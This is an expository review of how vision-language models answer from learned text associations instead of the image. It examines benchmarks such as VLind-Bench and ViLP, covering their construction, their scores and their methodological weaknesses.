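# Measuring how far vision-language models rely on text instead of images

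## What language priors are and why they are hard to measure

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Some of their answers depend little on the image. When a user asks what colour the banana in a picture is, a VLM may answer "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow, even if this one is blue. Researchers use the term "language prior" for an answer the model favours because of learned knowledge or word patterns, before it takes the image into account.

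Language priors are often useful, because the usual answer is usually right and a picture may be dark or blurred. They cause errors when the picture differs from the usual case, and in medical imaging or factory inspection, those differences are what people want to find. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Seeing is Believing*. A boy in a picture has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and the prompt asks what he wrote. Most of the leading models answered 114, the correct answer to the sum. Ma and colleagues found errors of this kind in all 24 models they tested, including GPT-5.5.

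### How a VLM produces an answer

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projection and a language model. In a common design described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers then mix information between the vectors, so that each one reflects its own square and something of the whole scene.

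A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a vector too. The projection makes the image vectors fit that format. LLaVA, an early open VLM, multiplies the image features Z by a trained matrix W to get H = WZ, a sequence of "visual tokens" with the same number of dimensions as word vectors (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then handles visual tokens and word tokens alike. In the related Qwen2.5-VL, for example, image vectors enter the language model's context the same way any other token does (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

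The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the answer so far:

P(answer | image, question) = P(t₁ | image, question) × P(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × …

When a model is asked "Is the banana yellow?", its first token, "yes" or "no", determines the answer. The formula includes the image as a condition but doesn't require it to change the result. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL was trained on text before it was connected to an image encoder. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, point out that text alone teaches such models visual facts, such as that chickens have two legs and the US flag has 50 stars. Text also links bananas with yellow, so the question by itself can give "yes" a high probability, which the visual tokens of a blue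 banana have to outweigh. Training on photographs does not necessarily fix this, because most photographed bananas are yellow, and a model that answers from the words usually gets the same reward as one that answers from the picture.

Newer designs mix the inputs earlier. Qwen3.5, for example, learns from interleaved text, image and video tokens from the start, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). But it still learns from a lot of text, and the Qwen3.5 models that Ma and colleagues tested also gave answers that matched their priors when the image contradicted them.

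If a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a banana in a picture is yellow, that is almost no evidence that it used the picture. *CounterCount* (2026) makes the same point about counting, since a model that recognises the subject of an ordinary picture can give the right number without counting. This is why researchers are interested in counterfactual images, which contradict common knowledge, such as an image of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The canonical answer, which is the right one for the ordinary object, is wrong for such an image.

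The language prior does not always override the image. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs on 493 images of objects in unusual colours. Depending on the model, the colour in the image outscored the usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases. A useful test has to measure how often the prior overrides the image, and for which models and questions.

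### Three meanings of modality bias

Papers often discuss language priors under the broader name of modality bias, where a "modality" is a kind of input such as text, images or sound. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, define it as a state in which some modalities dominate learning while others contribute little. They express it as the contribution of the dominant modality divided by that of the neglected one, but add in a footnote that this ratio is meant for illustration, not calculation. The definition in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) is even broader and covers overreliance on "one modality or prior knowledge". The term is so loose that three different things are treated as one.

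One kind of reliance on text is the language prior in the strict sense, where a model favors what it learned in training over what the image shows. The user supplies only a picture and a neutral question, so the answer that competes with the image comes from the model's training.

Another form of reliance on text is a preference for supplied text over a supplied image. Suppose a caption says that a cup is green, but the photograph shows a red cup. Cups have no usual colour, so learned knowledge is of little help, and the model's answer shows which input it follows. Models can also prefer the image. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a benchmark that sets text, images and audio against one another, found that Gemma4 strongly favoured the image. Qwen2.5 more often favoured none of the inputs, though its answers shifted towards whichever input came last before the question. What counts as an error is also less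 obvious here, because a caption is evidence too.

The term "language priors" also covers benchmarks whose questions people or models can answer from the text alone. Zheng and colleagues replaced the pictures in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, with plain white ones. With four answer choices, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 34.9%, compared with 48.3% with the real pictures and 25% expected from random guessing. Such a result reflects the questions at least as much as the model. A VLM that guesses well from the wording when the picture is blank may still follow the picture when given a real one.

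Zheng and colleagues attribute modality bias to the density of information in text, the maturity of language models compared with image encoders, and training objectives that reward shortcuts through language. All three explanations are plausible, but blanking out images in one family of models is not enough to distinguish between them.

### From answer statistics to strange images

Concern about language priors predates VLMs. Around 2015, researchers began to train models on visual question answering (VQA), using a dataset of about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that a question's wording often predicted its answer. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87%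 accuracy. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and seldom asked about, for example, a clock tower unless there was one. A model that received no images reached 48% accuracy on the dataset, compared with 60% for the best model with images.

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, a second version of the dataset, by pairing pictures. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one in which the same question had a different answer. Models trained on the old data scored about six to seven points lower on the new test. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. In one typical case, they needed a picture of a banana that was not yellow.

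The pairing weakened the priors, but the common answers in the training questions were still common in the test questions, so learning them still raised a model's score. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) redivided the data so that each type of question had different common answers in training and testing. In the first of the resulting datasets, VQA-CP, the top answer to "What sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. On the version made from VQA v2, the best model's accuracy fell from 60% to 36%, and that of a model without images fell from 43% to 16%. The remaining 20-point gap shows that the better model did use the images, though much less than its old score suggested.

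In that work, a language prior was a regularity in one training set, which researchers could rearrange. The priors of a modern VLM come from text gathered across the web, and nobody can rebalance that text so that blue bananas are as common as yellow ones. Changing the pictures was easier, and by 2023 image generators could produce the pictures that the workers had failed to find.

*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) presented WHOOPS!, a set of 500 strange images that 30 designers made with image generators. One shows Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. Models had to explain what was odd, write a caption, match captions to images and answer questions. According to *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), most of the questions are plain and do not steer a model towards a particular wrong answer, so WHOOPS! tests common sense more than language priors.

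ROME (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,563 generated images of objects with an unusual colour, shape, material, size or position. Models answer yes/no questions about whether the object is present and whether it has the usual or the unusual property. Six models recognised the objects in 91% to 98% of images, but the best identified the unusual property in only 64%.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions on subjects such as charts, maps and optical illusions. People edited 181 of the images to change the right answer. GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, answered only 31% of questions correctly across all versions of the image.

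### What a wrong answer can mean

Low scores on strange images are easy to read as proof of language priors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, explain why that reading is too quick. One of their examples is a picture of a red banana beside a yellow apple, with the question "Is the banana yellow?" A model that answers "yes" is wrong, but the error has several possible sources:

- A language prior: the link between bananas and yellow outweighs the picture.
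- Failure to detect the altered detail: the model does not register the banana's colour, or attaches the apple's yellow to it.
- Missing knowledge: the model has no firm association between bananas and any colour, and guesses.
- Commonsense bias: the model is reluctant to affirm something contrary to common sense, even when text in the prompt states it.
- A habit of answering "yes", whatever the question.
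- An unclear image or question, on which people would disagree as well.

The habit of answering "yes" is the easiest to expose. Zhou and colleagues took 20 images from ROME and asked about objects that were not there. LLaVA answered "yes" every time and InstructBLIP 5% of the time, so LLaVA's 98% score for recognising objects is close to worthless, while InstructBLIP's 95% is credible. ROME's questions about properties therefore come in opposed pairs, and a model must get both right. Vo and colleagues raise another objection to yes/no questions. A question such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" suggests the canonical answer, so the wording may cause an error that looks like a failure to use the image.

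It is hard to check what a model knows. With a blank image, all six models in ROME gave consistent answers about the normal properties of objects less than a third of the time. Yet when Zhou and colleagues asked LLaVA 20 such questions in open form, it gave sensible answers to 75%. Much of the apparent ignorance came from how the questions were phrased. Results on WHOOPS! point to a different gap, which failures of vision can't explain. Given an accurate written description instead of the picture, GPT-3 still explained only 68% of the oddities acceptably, compared with 95% for people.

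Unclear images are a practical problem, because image generators tend to produce the ordinary object even when asked for an unusual one. Zhou and colleagues generated more than 21,000 pictures of objects with odd colours, shapes and materials and kept 1,263. They kept an image only if all three annotators accepted it, and the annotators agreed only moderately on whether an object had the intended property. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports the same difficulty with newer generators and lists ambiguity and poor quality among the reasons for rejecting images. Questions can also be unclear even when the picture is clear. Ma and colleagues give the example "what color is the watermelon?", which could refer to the flesh or the rind.

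Errors caused by a language prior are hardest to distinguish from those caused by a missed visual detail. Guan and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing a model's answers about an original image and an edited version. If the model was right about the original and gave the same answer for the edited version, they attributed the error to learned knowledge. By their rules, 22% of GPT-4V's failures came from language, 46% came from misreading the image, and 32% were mixed or uncertain. But a model that overlooked the edit would also repeat its first answer, so some of the 22% may have come from missed details.

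Looking at which wrong answer a model gives helps somewhat to distinguish reliance on priors from trouble reading the image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) sorts answers into correct, prior-following and other, and finds that a large share are prior-following. If the pictures were merely confusing, the errors would probably be more varied. But a model that recognises a dog and overlooks its fifth leg also answers "four", just as a model with a strong prior does.

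*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) samples several answers to the same question. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight samples than with one, which the paper treats as evidence that the visual information was available but the prior suppressed it. This inference is weaker than it looks, because eight samples also give a guessing model more chances to be right.

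Lee and colleagues designed VLind-Bench to rule out some of these explanations before scoring. A model's answer about an item's counterfactual image counts towards the language-prior score only if the model has passed checks of knowledge, object recognition and commonsense bias on that item.

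## VLind-Bench and its four true-or-false tests

Every item in VLind-Bench begins with a short description of something that contradicts common knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' example, the Statue of Liberty holds a sword instead of a torch. The item includes a generated picture of the statue with a sword, an ordinary picture of it with its torch, and several one-sentence statements. A model gets one picture and one statement at a time and has to answer "True" or "False". Lee and colleagues use these parts to make the language prior test and the three checks that come before it.

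### One item, four tests

The commonsense knowledge test uses the ordinary picture. The model judges the statements "The Statue of Liberty is holding a torch" and "The Statue of Liberty is holding a sword", with a prompt to decide "based on common sense". The right answers are "True" for the torch and "False" for the sword. A model that has not learned what the statue normally holds has no prior to override, so a correct answer about the sword in a later test would be little evidence that it can override one.

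In the visual perception test, the model receives the counterfactual image and should classify "There is Statue of Liberty" as true and "There is umbrella" as false. Lee and colleagues use the counterfactual image here to check whether the model recognises the object in the same picture that the final test uses.

The commonsense bias test states the answer in the prompt. The model receives the counterfactual image along with the sentence "The Statue of Liberty is holding a sword instead of a torch" and the instruction "Forget real-world common sense and just follow the information provided in the context." It then judges the sword and torch statements again, and this time the sword statement is true. If a model still rejects the sword statement, Lee and colleagues attribute this to commonsense bias, not to a language prior.

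For the language prior test, Lee and colleagues remove the sentence that describes the picture and tell the model to answer "based on the image". The image, the two statements and the instruction to forget common sense stay the same. Some models accept the sword when the text mentions it but go back to the torch when only the picture shows the sword. The researchers conclude that such a model relies on a language prior.

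A model passes a test only if it judges both of the test's statements correctly. A model that always answers "True" gets half of the statements right but fails every test. One that guesses at random passes a test 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

All items count towards the knowledge and perception scores. An item counts towards the commonsense bias score only if the model passed its knowledge test. It counts towards the language prior score only if the model passed the commonsense bias test and the perception test too. For a test T, the pipeline score is

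S_T = (1 / M_T) × Σᵢ P_T(i)

Here M_T is the number of items on which the model passed the tests required before T. P_T(i) is 1 if the model passed both those tests and T on item i, and 0 otherwise. If a model passes the tests required before the language prior test on 100 items, and passes the language prior test on 60 of those, its score is 60%. A higher score means less reliance on the prior. Lee and colleagues also report plain accuracy, which is the pass rate over all items regardless of the earlier tests.

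### Building the items

Lee and colleagues chose 11 concepts: climate, colour, diet, folklore, habitat, history, landmark, location, size, time and weight. For each one, GPT-4 wrote 50 "triples", modelled on three handwritten examples. A triple consists of a description of a counterfactual situation, a statement that is true in that situation and one that is false. Three graduate students reviewed all 550 triples and kept the 421 that at least two of them accepted. They were told to reject a triple if the situation was not counterfactual, or if either statement was not clearly true or clearly false.

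OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 then produced 12 images for each description, four each in photorealistic, illustration and cartoon styles. The students also voted on these 5,052 images. An image was acceptable if it showed whether the two statements were true, even if it did not match the description exactly. The students accepted 2,274 images (45%) and dropped the 119 triples that had no acceptable image. Each of the remaining 302 triples also has one ordinary picture, which brings the total to 2,576 images.

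Some concepts were much easier to draw than others. Of the 50 triples about diet, such as a moose eating macaroni and cheese, 43 remained, with an average of almost 11 usable counterfactual images each. Only 13 triples remained for colour and 13 for folklore. For weight, 36 triples remained, but on average only about three of the 12 images for each were usable. Diet and habitat together make up 28% of the items, so the overall scores are weighted towards subjects that an image generator can draw well.

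Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to help screen the finished items. They gave it the knowledge and perception tests, inspected the items it failed, and corrected faulty pictures or nouns. This gives GPT-4o a small advantage on those two tests, because the screening did not catch faulty items that GPT-4o happened to pass but other models might fail.

### Scores from 2024 and later

The table gives the 2024 results in percent. The last column is an upper limit on how many of the 302 items counted towards the language prior score. It is 302 multiplied by the knowledge and commonsense bias scores, and the actual number may be lower because the model must also pass the perception test on those items.

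| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Commonsense bias | Language prior (pipeline) | Language prior (plain accuracy) | Items reaching the last test, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 272 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 88.1 | 97.7 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 209 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 80.5 | 90.4 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 65.5 | 187 |
| GPT-4V | 90.1 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 247 |
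| MiniCPM-V-2 2.8B | 76.2 | 98.3 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 34.1 | 130 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 80.5 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 44.5 | 150 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 46.7 | 217 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 66.6 | 79.5 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 109 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 74 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6 | 73.5 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | 0.0 | 0 |

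Lee and colleagues concluded that every model except GPT-4o relied on language priors. They also found that larger models and models trained on human corrections did better.

The commonsense bias scores are hard to interpret. Vicuna 13B, the language model in LLaVA-1.5 13B, passed the commonsense bias test on 69.2% of all items when given only the text, compared with 31.5% for LLaVA. OmniLMM's language model passed 40.7%, while the full VLM passed 79.5%. So a VLM does not simply inherit its commonsense bias from its language model. Random guessing passes 25% of pairs, so InstructBLIP 7B's 28.2% could reflect erratic answers as easily as a reluctance to contradict common sense.

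LLaVA-1.5 7B's scores of zero almost certainly do not measure its knowledge or its ability to interpret images. Random guessing would pass about 75 of the 302 knowledge tests, so passing none requires a systematic pattern, such as always answering "True". Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a LLaVA model. Vicuna 7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 7B, also scored zero without any picture.

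The effects of further training fit this explanation. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* reports that ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's plain accuracy on the language prior test from 0 to 25.4%. The model would score about the same if it switched from always answering "True" to guessing, so the gain may not reflect greater use of images. The paper's own training method reached 44.0%, which guessing cannot explain. Lee and colleagues tested another retrained version of the same model. It passed the language prior test on 35.7% of items but the much easier perception test on only 8.3%, perhaps because it still tended to answer "True" when asked about absent objects.

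Newer open models do better than the old LLaVA models. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* reports VLind-Bench accuracies of 81.4% for Qwen3-VL 32B, 75.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B, 75.0% for GLM-4.1V 9B, 69.6% for InternVL3.5 8B and 60.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 40.8% for LLaVA-NeXT 34B. These accuracies are not comparable with the 2024 pipeline scores, and probably not with the 2024 plain accuracies either. Each model's accuracy and its share of answers that follow the prior add up to about 100%, as they would if every question had two possible answers and each question was scored separately. Guessing would then give about 50% instead of 25%. Between 19% and 40% of the five newer models' answers still followed the prior.

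### Equal accuracies, unequal pipeline scores

LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B have almost the same plain accuracy on the language prior test, 20.9% and 21.0%, but their pipeline scores are 42.0 and 14.6. Lee and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that the pipeline adds information. They are right that plain accuracy is incomplete, since both accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing and are weak evidence of whether either model used the pictures. But the two pipeline scores come from different items, so they are hard to compare.

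InstructBLIP 7B passed the knowledge test on 58.6% of items and the commonsense bias test on 28.2% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives about 17%, or 50 of the 302 items, and the perception test may have removed more. The same calculation leaves 74 items for LLaVA-1.5 13B and 272 for GPT-4o.

InstructBLIP 7B scored 14.6% on the few items for which it qualified, against 21.0% overall, while LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 42.0% on its qualifying items, against 20.9% overall. With so few items, each pipeline score has a standard error of roughly five or six percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between the two models' pipeline scores, but differences in which items they qualified for might. OmniLMM's pipeline score was 99.0 for diet and 0.0 for weight, so a model that mostly qualifies on diet items will look far better than one that mostly qualifies on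 weight items. The prompts also differed, because the InstructBLIP models gave no usable responses to the standard prompt and Lee and colleagues moved the question to the end for them.

The ranking of the stronger models also depends on which score is used. OmniLMM is ahead of GPT-4V on the pipeline score, 81.4 to 77.6, but behind it on plain accuracy, 66.4% to 75.6%. A fairer comparison would use only the items on which both models passed all three checks, but Lee and colleagues do not report one.

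The commonsense bias check may also remove the strongest priors. If a model still answers that the statue holds a torch after reading that it holds a sword, its association between the statue and the torch is probably very strong, but the pipeline excludes that item from the language prior score. For InstructBLIP 7B, the check excluded 127 of the 177 items that had passed the knowledge test. The pipeline score therefore covers only priors that a model can set aside when given contradicting text, and it may understate how often learned knowledge determines the model's answers overall.

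### Checks on the text and images

GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's text and DALL-E 3 drew most of its pictures. OpenAI made both, as well as the model with the highest score. To test whether this favored OpenAI's models, Lee and colleagues wrote 33 triples by hand, three for each concept, and made 132 images with Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. GPT-4o's pipeline score rose slightly, from 89.8 on the main set to 93.8 on the new one. GPT-4V went from 77.6 to 75.8, LLaVA-NeXT 72B from 58.6 to 60.9 and OmniLMM from 81.4 to 76.8. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's models did not score well because of OpenAI's pictures.

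MiniCPM-V-2 is the exception. Its pipeline score fell from 68.1 to 50.0, although its plain accuracy rose from 34.1% to 39.4%. It could have qualified for the last test on at most 14 of the 33 handmade items, so a few answers could account for the drop. Lee and colleagues say that performance on the two sets does not differ significantly, but with only 33 items, they could detect only a large difference.

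Image style made little difference to the scores of two of the three models compared. GPT-4o scored 92.3 on photorealistic images, 90.1 on illustrations and 91.9 on cartoons, and OmniLMM varied by a similar amount. LLaVA-NeXT 72B scored 65.0 on photorealistic images but only 59.1 on illustrations and 58.2 on cartoons. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may treat drawings as less realistic and rely on common sense instead. The altered detail may also be harder to see in a drawing. The test items also differed slightly between styles, since even the knowledge scores, which do not depend on the counterfactual images, changed slightly.

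In principle, neither the knowledge test nor the commonsense bias test needs a picture, because the first is about general knowledge and the second about accepting a written description. Lee and colleagues included pictures because there was no established way to give VLMs text alone. As another check, they tried replacing the pictures with a plain white image or an image of the prompt's text in black on white.

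With the white image, GPT-4o's knowledge score fell from 93.0 to 85.1, LLaVA-NeXT 72B's from 94.4 to 88.4 and OmniLMM's from 88.1 to 79.1. Lee and colleagues say the scores fell because the original pictures contained useful information and because blank images are unlike anything the models were trained on. If the first reason is right, the knowledge test is flawed, because a model can pass it by looking at the picture. For example, the ordinary picture of the statue shows its torch, so the model doesn't need to know what the statue usually holds. Such items then count in the language prior score even though the model may have no prior about them.

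The commonsense bias test held up better. With a white image, GPT-4o's plain accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.4% and LLaVA-NeXT 72B's from 75.5% to 74.2%, so these two models evidently followed the written description and hardly needed the picture. OmniLMM's accuracy fell further, from 79.5% to 72.8% with the white image and to 68.2% with the image of text. Its passes on the original test may therefore depend partly on the picture, so for OmniLMM the test does not cleanly separate reluctance to contradict common sense from failure to use the image.

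### Whether a final failure isolates the language prior

Lee and colleagues tried to create items that models fail "if and only if" they rely on language priors. The checks rule out some other explanations for a failure, but several remain.

The most serious gap is that the perception test does not check whether the model can recognize the sword. It only checks whether the model can tell that the statue is there and an umbrella is not. If the image encoder represents the statue well but captures the object in its hand only as something long and raised, the model would pass all three checks and then answer "torch". VLind-Bench would count this as reliance on a language prior. That is true in a sense, because the model used prior knowledge to fill in what the encoder missed. But this model needs better vision, whereas a model that recognizes the sword and still answers "torch" needs to give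 the image more weight.

Some perception questions do not concern the altered object. In the sample items that Lee and colleagues published, the perception statements for a picture of an ant as big as a dog are about a person and a waterfall. For Vikings living in a rainforest, they are about a rainforest and a laptop. A statement such as "There is a sword" would have been a better check for the statue, because a sword in a picture does not contradict common sense. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* cites VLind-Bench as evidence that many errors arise when models decide on an answer, not when they perceive the image, but the perception test is too easy to support that conclusion.

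In other items, the picture alone is not enough to determine the answer. Weight is the clearest case because it isn't visible. In the sample item, a gummy bear and a metal filing cabinet sit on a seesaw, and the cabinet's side has gone up. The model has to notice the tilt and infer that the gummy bear is heavier. GPT-4o passed every knowledge test about weight, but its language prior score was only 61.0. OmniLMM passed 94.4% of the same tests, but its language prior score was 0.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models lack a robust concept of weight that carries over to counterfactual situations. Reviewers accepted few of the weight images, so unclear pictures are at least as likely an explanation.

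Some of the statements that VLind-Bench treats as false are not clearly false. One sample picture shows Athens covered in snow, and the model has to reject the statement that Athens is known for its Mediterranean climate and ancient ruins. The city could still be known for both on a snowy day, and the description of the scene includes the Acropolis. Another picture shows flamingos on a glacial lake, and the model has to deny that flamingos are native to warm, shallow lakes. For a picture of a knight on a motorcycle, it has to deny that motorcycles were unavailable in the time of knights. A model could see each picture perfectly, answer "True" and fail. GPT-4o rarely failed, scoring 98.2 for habitat and 100.0 for time, but OmniLMM scored 86.7 and 80.7, and some of its failures may be reasonable answers.

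The knowledge test has similar problems with folklore. Its sample item requires the model to agree, "based on common sense", that a dragon is breathing fire at a castle. A model could disagree because dragons don't exist. GPT-4o passed only 8 of the 13 folklore items, its lowest knowledge score for any concept.

The pass-or-fail score also hides which wrong answers a model gave. In the statue example, there are three ways to fail the last test:

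- "True" for the torch and "False" for the sword
- "True" for both
- "False" for both

A language prior predicts only the first kind of failure. The other two may come from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, or from an ambiguous item such as the one about Athens, where a careful model might accept both statements. The earlier tests make a fixed habit less likely, because a model that always gives the same answer fails them too. But a weaker tendency could still affect the results, especially for models that qualify on only a few items. Publishing separate counts for the three kinds of failure would show how many are the kind a prior predicts.

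A pass on the language prior test is also ambiguous, because a model could pass without looking at the picture. The unusual statement is always the true one, and the prompt tells the model to forget common sense, so the model could work out which statement agrees with common sense and reject it. One could measure how often this happens by running the test with blank images, but Lee and colleagues replaced the pictures in the other tests and kept the originals in this one.

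Indirect evidence suggests that at least one model does use the picture. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the image. The more the image changed the states in the later layers, the more likely the model was to answer a VLind-Bench question correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.72. There would be no obvious reason for such a strong relationship if the model were simply reversing common sense. This does not establish that GPT-4o also uses the picture, because GPT-4o follows instructions better and outside researchers cannot inspect its internal states.

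The instruction to forget common sense also makes the test unlike ordinary use. Someone who asks what a statue is holding does not usually warn the model that the answer may be strange. A model that passes with the warning could fail without it, so VLind-Bench may underestimate how often priors cause errors in practice. The instruction is also slightly confusing because it tells the model to follow "the context", but the only context in the language prior test is the image. Lee and colleagues used one fixed prompt for nearly all models and list this among their limitations, since small changes in wording can change a model's answers. The InstructBLIP models are an extreme example because they needed a different prompt to respond at all.

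VLind-Bench does not measure whether a model prefers supplied text over images. It supplies descriptions only in the commonsense bias test, where they agree with the picture, so a model that would believe a false caption can pass all four tests. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) credit VLind-Bench with testing language priors and verifying basic capabilities, but not with separating reliance on learned knowledge from reliance on misleading text in the prompt.

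VLind-Bench uses the same canonical answer for every model. Its knowledge test checks whether a model accepts that answer when shown it, but not what the model would have answered on its own. Ma and colleagues instead ask each model the question with a blank image and treat the model's answer as its prior.

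## Several images per question and priors measured model by model

A model could pass VLind-Bench's final test without using the picture, because the unusual statement is always the true one. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, by Luo, Cao and colleagues, introduces ViLP, a benchmark that makes this much harder. Each of its 300 questions comes with three pictures, each with a different right answer. One picture shows the ordinary case and the other two depart from it in different ways, so a model that merely rejects the usual answer still has to work out which unusual answer is right.

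Like VLind-Bench, ViLP assumes that every model has the same prior. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, to avoid that assumption.

### One question, three pictures

One ViLP prompt begins "A soccer ball is typically a sphere" and then asks for the shape of the large soccer ball in the image. The three pictures show a round ball, a cube-shaped ball and a ring-shaped ball, so the right answers are "sphere" (the canonical answer), "cube" and "torus". The model gets one picture at a time and must reply with one word.

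Luo and colleagues calculate two numbers:

- Score = the share of right answers on the 600 counterfactual images
- Prior = the share of right answers on the 300 ordinary images

A model that answered "sphere" every time, and did the same on all other questions, would have a Prior of 100% and a Score of 0%.

Luo and colleagues also set out formally what makes a good item. Here Q is the question, I is a counterfactual image, and the δs are thresholds:

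- P(canonical answer | Q) ≥ δ₁, so the words alone strongly suggest the usual answer.
- P(right answer | Q, I) ≥ δ₂, so the picture makes the right answer clear.
- P(right answer | Q) ≤ δ₄ and P(canonical answer | Q, I) ≤ δ₄, so the right answer is unlikely without the picture and the usual one is unlikely with it.

The picture must also change the whole distribution of answers by at least δ₃, as measured by a standard distance between distributions. The people who wrote and reviewed the items used these conditions as a guide, judging them by what a person would expect. People wrote most of the questions, and language models suggested others. The image generators DALL-E 3 and Flux produced the pictures, sometimes after hundreds of attempts to depict one answer.

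People scored 98.33% on the counterfactual images and 99.67% on the ordinary ones, while GPT-4o scored 66.17% and 91.00%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest Score of any model, 70.00%. These results are from early 2025 and cover models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. The human participants were PhD-level recruits who answered aloud, and Luo and colleagues later added the participants' answers to the lists of accepted synonyms. This may have raised the human score a little, but it cannot explain the 32-point gap between people and GPT-4o on the counterfactual images.

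Without any pictures, GPT-4o gave the canonical answer to 92.33% of ViLP's questions and none of the 600 unusual answers. ViLP's questions also suggest a single answer more strongly than WHOOPS! questions do. When GPT-4o answered each question five times without a picture, it gave an average of 2.58 different answers per question for WHOOPS! and 1.10 for ViLP.

Some errors look like clear cases of a language prior. One prompt states that camels have humps and asks which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered "camel" for all three pictures, but the right answers for two of them were "horse" and "tiger". Other errors are unrelated to the canonical answer. In a question about the shape of the moon, the right answers were "round", "hexagon" and "dodecagon", and the same four models answered "octagonal" or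 "polygonal" for one picture. The Score counts both kinds of error the same way.

The Prior score helps identify models with other problems. InternVL2-76B had a Score of 42.67% but a Prior of only 47.67%, so it did almost as badly on ordinary pictures, where a language prior would have helped. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67% and 3.00%, mainly because it ignored the instruction to answer in a single word. When Luo and colleagues had a GPT model judge the content of its longer replies, about 45% were right for the counterfactual images and 93% for the ordinary ones.

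An experiment with damaged images complicates the idea that models fall back on their priors when they cannot see well. As Luo and colleagues blurred or pixelated the images, Scores fell quickly, as expected, but Prior stayed at only around 50%. GPT-4o also did worse on the ordinary questions with a damaged image than with no image. If it had ignored the images it could not read, it should have done about equally well.

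### The sentence before the question

Luo and colleagues call the opening sentence, such as the one about soccer balls, a "distractor fact". It is true, but it contains the canonical answer, and they expected it to mislead models. They also ran the benchmark without it to measure its effect. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Score, with sentence | Score, without | Prior, with sentence | Prior, without |
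|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.33 | 98.67 | 99.67 | 96.67 |
| GPT-4o | 66.17 | 56.00 | 91.00 | 87.67 |
| GPT-4V | 57.67 | 38.33 | 88.33 | 85.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.00 | 59.33 | 84.33 | 86.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.50 | 69.17 | 83.33 | 79.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.33 | 41.50 | 81.00 | 73.67 |
| GPT-4o, no picture | 0.00 | 0.17 | 92.33 | 71.33 |

LLaVA-1.5 13B and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the sentence, while GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. In one item, the prompt mentions the narwhal's long tusk and the picture shows a dolphin with a tusk. With the sentence, GPT-4o answered "dolphin" and LLaVA answered "narwhal". Without it, GPT-4o answered "narwhal" and LLaVA answered "dolphin".

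Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence helps stronger models by making clear what the question is about. It may also hint that the image is unusual, since there is little reason to say that soccer balls are "typically" spheres and then ask about the shape of this one unless it is different. A model that picks up on the hint might look more carefully, so GPT-4o's 66.17% probably overstates how well it would do with a plain question, and its 56.00% is closer to ordinary use.

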